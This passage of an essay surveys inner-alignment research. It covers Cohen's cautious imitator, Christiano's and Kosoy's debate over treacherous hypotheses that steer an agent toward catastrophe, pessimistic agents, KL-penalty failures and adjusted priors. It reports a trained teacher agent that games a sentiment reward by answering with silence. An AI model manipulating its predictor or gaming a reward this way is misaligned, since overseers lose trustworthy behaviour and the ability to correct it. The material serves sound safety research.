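Cohen announced the imitator in a forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, which presented the result as a limit on what inner agents could accomplish. Christiano's main objection was that the imitator would make too many requests. Suppose N models are equally likely, and at each of N decisions exactly one model disagrees with all the others. Usually the odd one out is wrong, but at one decision it is the true model, and all the others recommend the same catastrophe. The imitator can't tell which decision that is, so it has to ask at all N. The number of requests grows as 1/w, and Christiano thought that w for a model of a person might be below 2 to the power of minus 100 trillion.

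Cohen agreed that this could happen in principle but called it "pretty preposterous" in the real world. Most wrong models would fail to predict even one paragraph of ordinary text, so early observations would remove at least half of the serious rivals at a time. Once only competent models remained, the number of requests would depend on the combined weight of the treacherous models divided by the weight of the true one. Cohen thought it acceptable for the number of requests to be proportional to this ratio.

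Christiano thought the ratio could be enormous. If the true model is a trillion bits long, he wouldn't be surprised if a treacherous one were 100 bits shorter. Someone could then add meaningless bits to the treacherous model in about 2¹⁰⁰ ways and still have something shorter than the true model. Cohen still thought the treacherous model would be longer, since it contains an honest one as a subroutine. Christiano replied that a program can be shorter than one of its subroutines if it generates the subroutine instead of listing it.

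This is the same disagreement they had about BoMAI's hypotheses. Asking for help doesn't avoid it, but does make the answer matter less. In BoMAI, a manipulative hypothesis with a lead of one bit determines the agent's actions. In the imitator, one request for help is enough to stop a single treacherous model with a lead of 100 bits, provided α is small enough to keep the true model in the set. The number of requests becomes unmanageable only if a great many such models make their false predictions at different times.

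Vanessa Kosoy sketched a cheaper rule for a choice between two actions. Assume that the manipulative models have a combined prior weight of at most ε, and the true model has at least δ. The imitator acts if the models favouring one action outweigh those favouring the other by more than ε, or if no surviving model favours the other action. Otherwise it asks. Each early request removes about half of the remaining weight, and each later one removes at least one model, so the total is roughly:

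log(1/ε) + ε/δ

With ε at 1% and δ at one in 100,000, this comes to about 1,000 requests. Christiano agreed that the sketch settled the matter for a person who behaves deterministically, but he thought there was a significant probability that ε/δ is 2¹⁰⁰ or more. He also worried about how much computation the rule would take, since efficient systems probably run one hypothesis most of the time and the rule requires running many. And if many systems used the rule, they might all stop to ask at once.

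Another commenter described how too large an α could get the demonstrator killed. With ten billion equally weighted models and α at one in 10,000, the imitator keeps only 10,000 models, so the true one is almost certainly missing. If those 10,000 all predict normal behavior until the demonstrator is distracted, and then all predict an action that kills the demonstrator, the imitator can take that action, and its later requests for help will go unanswered. Setting α below one in ten billion prevents this by keeping every model.

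Evan Hubinger, who coined the term "inner alignment", thought most of the danger came from the differences between neural network training and ideal Bayesian reasoning. Training normally finds a single model. Developers could train several networks and compare them, but networks trained the same way tend to behave alike, so they might all make the same mistake. Cohen claimed to have solved the problem only in theory, for ideal Bayesian reasoning.

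### Planning for the worst, or staying close to the mentor

An agent could seek reward instead of imitating, but plan for the worst plausible case. Cohen and Hutter describe an agent that collects its most probable world-models until they cover a chosen fraction of its beliefs, such as 95%. It then picks the policy whose lowest predicted reward among those models is highest, and calls the mentor if the mentor seems likely to do better or if every option has a worst case of 0. Overstating the reward for C no longer works, because the agent uses the honest model's lower prediction of 0.7. But if the set contains only the honest and manipulative models, the manipulative one can rule out B by predicting 0 for it, so the agent still prints C. To prevent this, the fraction must be high enough that the set also includes models that match the truth until something unprecedented happens and then predict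 zero reward forever. These models rule out C, but they also rule out B, so the agent prints A. Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes a given kind of unprecedented event by itself, provided its models can detect such events, and that it eventually does at least as well as its mentor. It can do better if, for example, the mentor flips a coin between two actions and one of them earns more. However, the required pessimism may be extreme. If the true model has a prior weight of one in a million and the variant that rules out C has a thousandth of that, 99% safety requires covering all but a hundred-billionth of the agent's beliefs. The agent is also intractable except with very simple models.

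The Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty from the previous section sounds more practical, since developers already use it on language models. Suppose BoMAI's mentor practically always gives A, and a predictor of the mentor gives B and C a probability of 0.001 each, so that the penalty for either answer is about 10 bits. If each bit costs 0.02 of reward, the planner with the underreported score for B compares these values:

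| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted score | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| After the penalty | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.50 |
| After the penalty, if a manipulative model has 10% of the predictor's weight | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.63 |

In the second row, the penalty works. The planner prints A, and the inner agent would have to overpromise to get C chosen. If the predicted scores were accurate, B would be worth 0.70 after the penalty, and the planner would print B. In the third row, a manipulative model of the mentor gives C a probability of 0.9. This reduces the penalty for C to about 3.5 bits, so the planner prints C.

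*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* shows that the penalty can fail even if nobody is manipulating the predictor. Take any model of the mentor, and any event E that has never happened, such as the first message that mentions a particular boiler. The predictor's collection also contains a variant that behaves like the original model until E and then switches to maximizing reward. The two have made identical predictions so far, so no amount of past data favours the original. After E, the predictor therefore has to give some probability to the mentor becoming a reward maximizer. This limits how much a nearly optimal policy can cost the agent:

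cost in bits ≤ K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d

K(x) is the length of the shortest program for x, U is the agent's reward function, and vξ is the value at which a search accepts a policy as good enough. The constant d covers the code for the search. If the terms add up to 100 bits, a total budget of 100 bits is enough for the agent to start earning near-maximal reward after E, even if no human would behave that way. An allowance of a tenth of a bit per message would reach that total after 1,000 messages.

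More training data helps very little, because it only requires E to be an event that hasn't happened yet. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

They also tested part of the argument on a language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, while the base version of Mixtral wrote the student's replies. A second program scored the sentiment of each reply from 0 to 1, and this score was the teacher's reward. The teacher could depart from what Mixtral would have written by a total of up to either 10 or 20 nats per conversation (about 14 or 29 bits).

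With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. The teacher used most of its budget on the first few silences, after which Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none. With 10 nats, the teacher did the same thing less reliably. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to behaviour with a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even that proportion of real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. When they asked GPT-3.5 to compare transcripts, it chose plain Mixtral over the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time and over the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time.

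The experiment shows that a trained agent can push a predictor into simple behaviour that the people it learned from would hardly ever show. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that the best policies for getting reward are simple, which the theorem also relies on. Mixtral also isn't an explicit Bayesian mixture, and the experiment involved no inner agent. The setup was stricter than normal practice in one respect, because the teacher couldn't exceed its budget however much reward was available.

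Their alternative is to replace "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The agent is still penalized for departing from a predictor, but the predictor is now the cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any of its leading models assigns. If the true model of the mentor is among those leading models, the imitator's probability for each action is never higher than the mentor's. Any policy that stays within the penalty limit relative to the imitator therefore also stays within it relative to the mentor. If the mentor would never print C, the penalty for printing C is infinite, and neither overstating the reward for C nor understating the reward for a rival action can offset it.

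B would exceed any finite budget here too, so this agent prints A. It could print B if the mentor occasionally did and the leading models agreed that the mentor does. A budget of 10 bits lets an agent concentrate on the best thousandth of what its mentor might say, which could be much better than the mentor's usual answer. A manipulative world-model could still steer the agent within that thousandth, but only towards things the mentor might have said anyway. Cohen and colleagues expect "decently superhuman performance" at best. Sometimes no policy will fit the budget, and the agent will have to ask for help. Nobody yet knows how to approximate the cautious imitator with a practical amount of computation. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models may be a step towards this, but they are reluctant to recommend one where a mistake could be catastrophic.

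### Changing the prior

The repairs so far allow for the possibility that a manipulative hypothesis ranks first or close to it. A better prior might keep it from ranking that high, and BoMAI could then print B without needing a mentor who would think of it.

One option is to penalise computation more heavily. In the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Wei Dai pointed out that the draft's penalty is fixed for each hypothesis, while the evidence for an accurate hypothesis keeps accumulating. If a slow hypothesis starts 1,000 bits behind and gains a tenth of a bit per episode, it takes the lead after 10,000 episodes. Making the penalty a thousand times heavier would only postpone this to ten million episodes. It would also delay slow honest hypotheses as well as slow manipulative ones, so it doesn't obviously favour either.

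Cohen's plan was to start with a penalty so heavy that BoMAI's best hypothesis was a series of coin flips, which would be useless but safe, and then to relax it gradually. This works only if BoMAI becomes useful before it becomes dangerous, and if people know when to stop. Wei Dai knew of no argument that such a range exists. (The memory penalty in the published design has a different purpose, which is to exclude hypotheses that track the outside world.)

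A more promising change would weight each hypothesis by the chance that a predictor like ours is reading its output. Simulated civilizations save bits by ignoring everything except predictors that matter. If the prior already assumed that the data were reaching such a predictor, the honest hypothesis would save those bits too. Here is the comparison with invented numbers:

| Bits needed | Ordinary prior | Adjusted prior |
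|---|---|---|
| Honest: laws of physics (600) plus location of the data | 600 + 400 = 1,000 | 600 + 360 = 960 |
| Simulators: their universe and signal (630) plus location of the data | 630 + 360 = 990 | 630 + 360 = 990 |

The simulators lead by 10 bits under the ordinary prior and trail by 30 under the adjusted one. Christiano and Cohen disagreed about whether this adjustment has a short description. Its length matters if a program inside the prior has to contain it, but adds no bits if designers build the adjustment into the prior itself, so they only have to specify it correctly.

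Christiano doubted that such changes could close the gap. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, he listed other flaws that simulators might exploit, including the choice of programming language, and said he was "kind of scared" of relying on the prior having no gaps. He preferred to aim for a system that reasons at least as well as any inner agent, so that if the inner agent notices that some decisions matter more than others, the system does too. Kosoy was more optimistic, arguing that a civilization that evolved in a universe favoured by some bias would probably share that bias and so aim at predictors in similar universes, which would make it a weaker competitor for ours.

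Kosoy also proposed a specific prior. It chooses a universe by the usual preference for short programs, then connects the universe to the data through a randomly wired machine whose number of internal states is drawn from a distribution with a high average. This gives every hypothesis room for a complex connecting rule, so simulators no longer gain by having a simpler one. Christiano had tried something similar and run into a problem with universes that perform every possible computation and leave the connecting rule to pick out the right one. Kosoy answered that picking out a program this way would add far more complexity than writing it down directly. Kosoy thought it should be possible to turn the proposal into a theorem, but had only sketched it.

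If an adjusted prior ranked the honest hypothesis first, BoMAI would print B and be no less useful to people. But the adjustment would not help expose a false prediction once a manipulative hypothesis ranked first. If the designers' correction were a few bits too small, BoMAI would print C, and nothing in its history would show that B was better.
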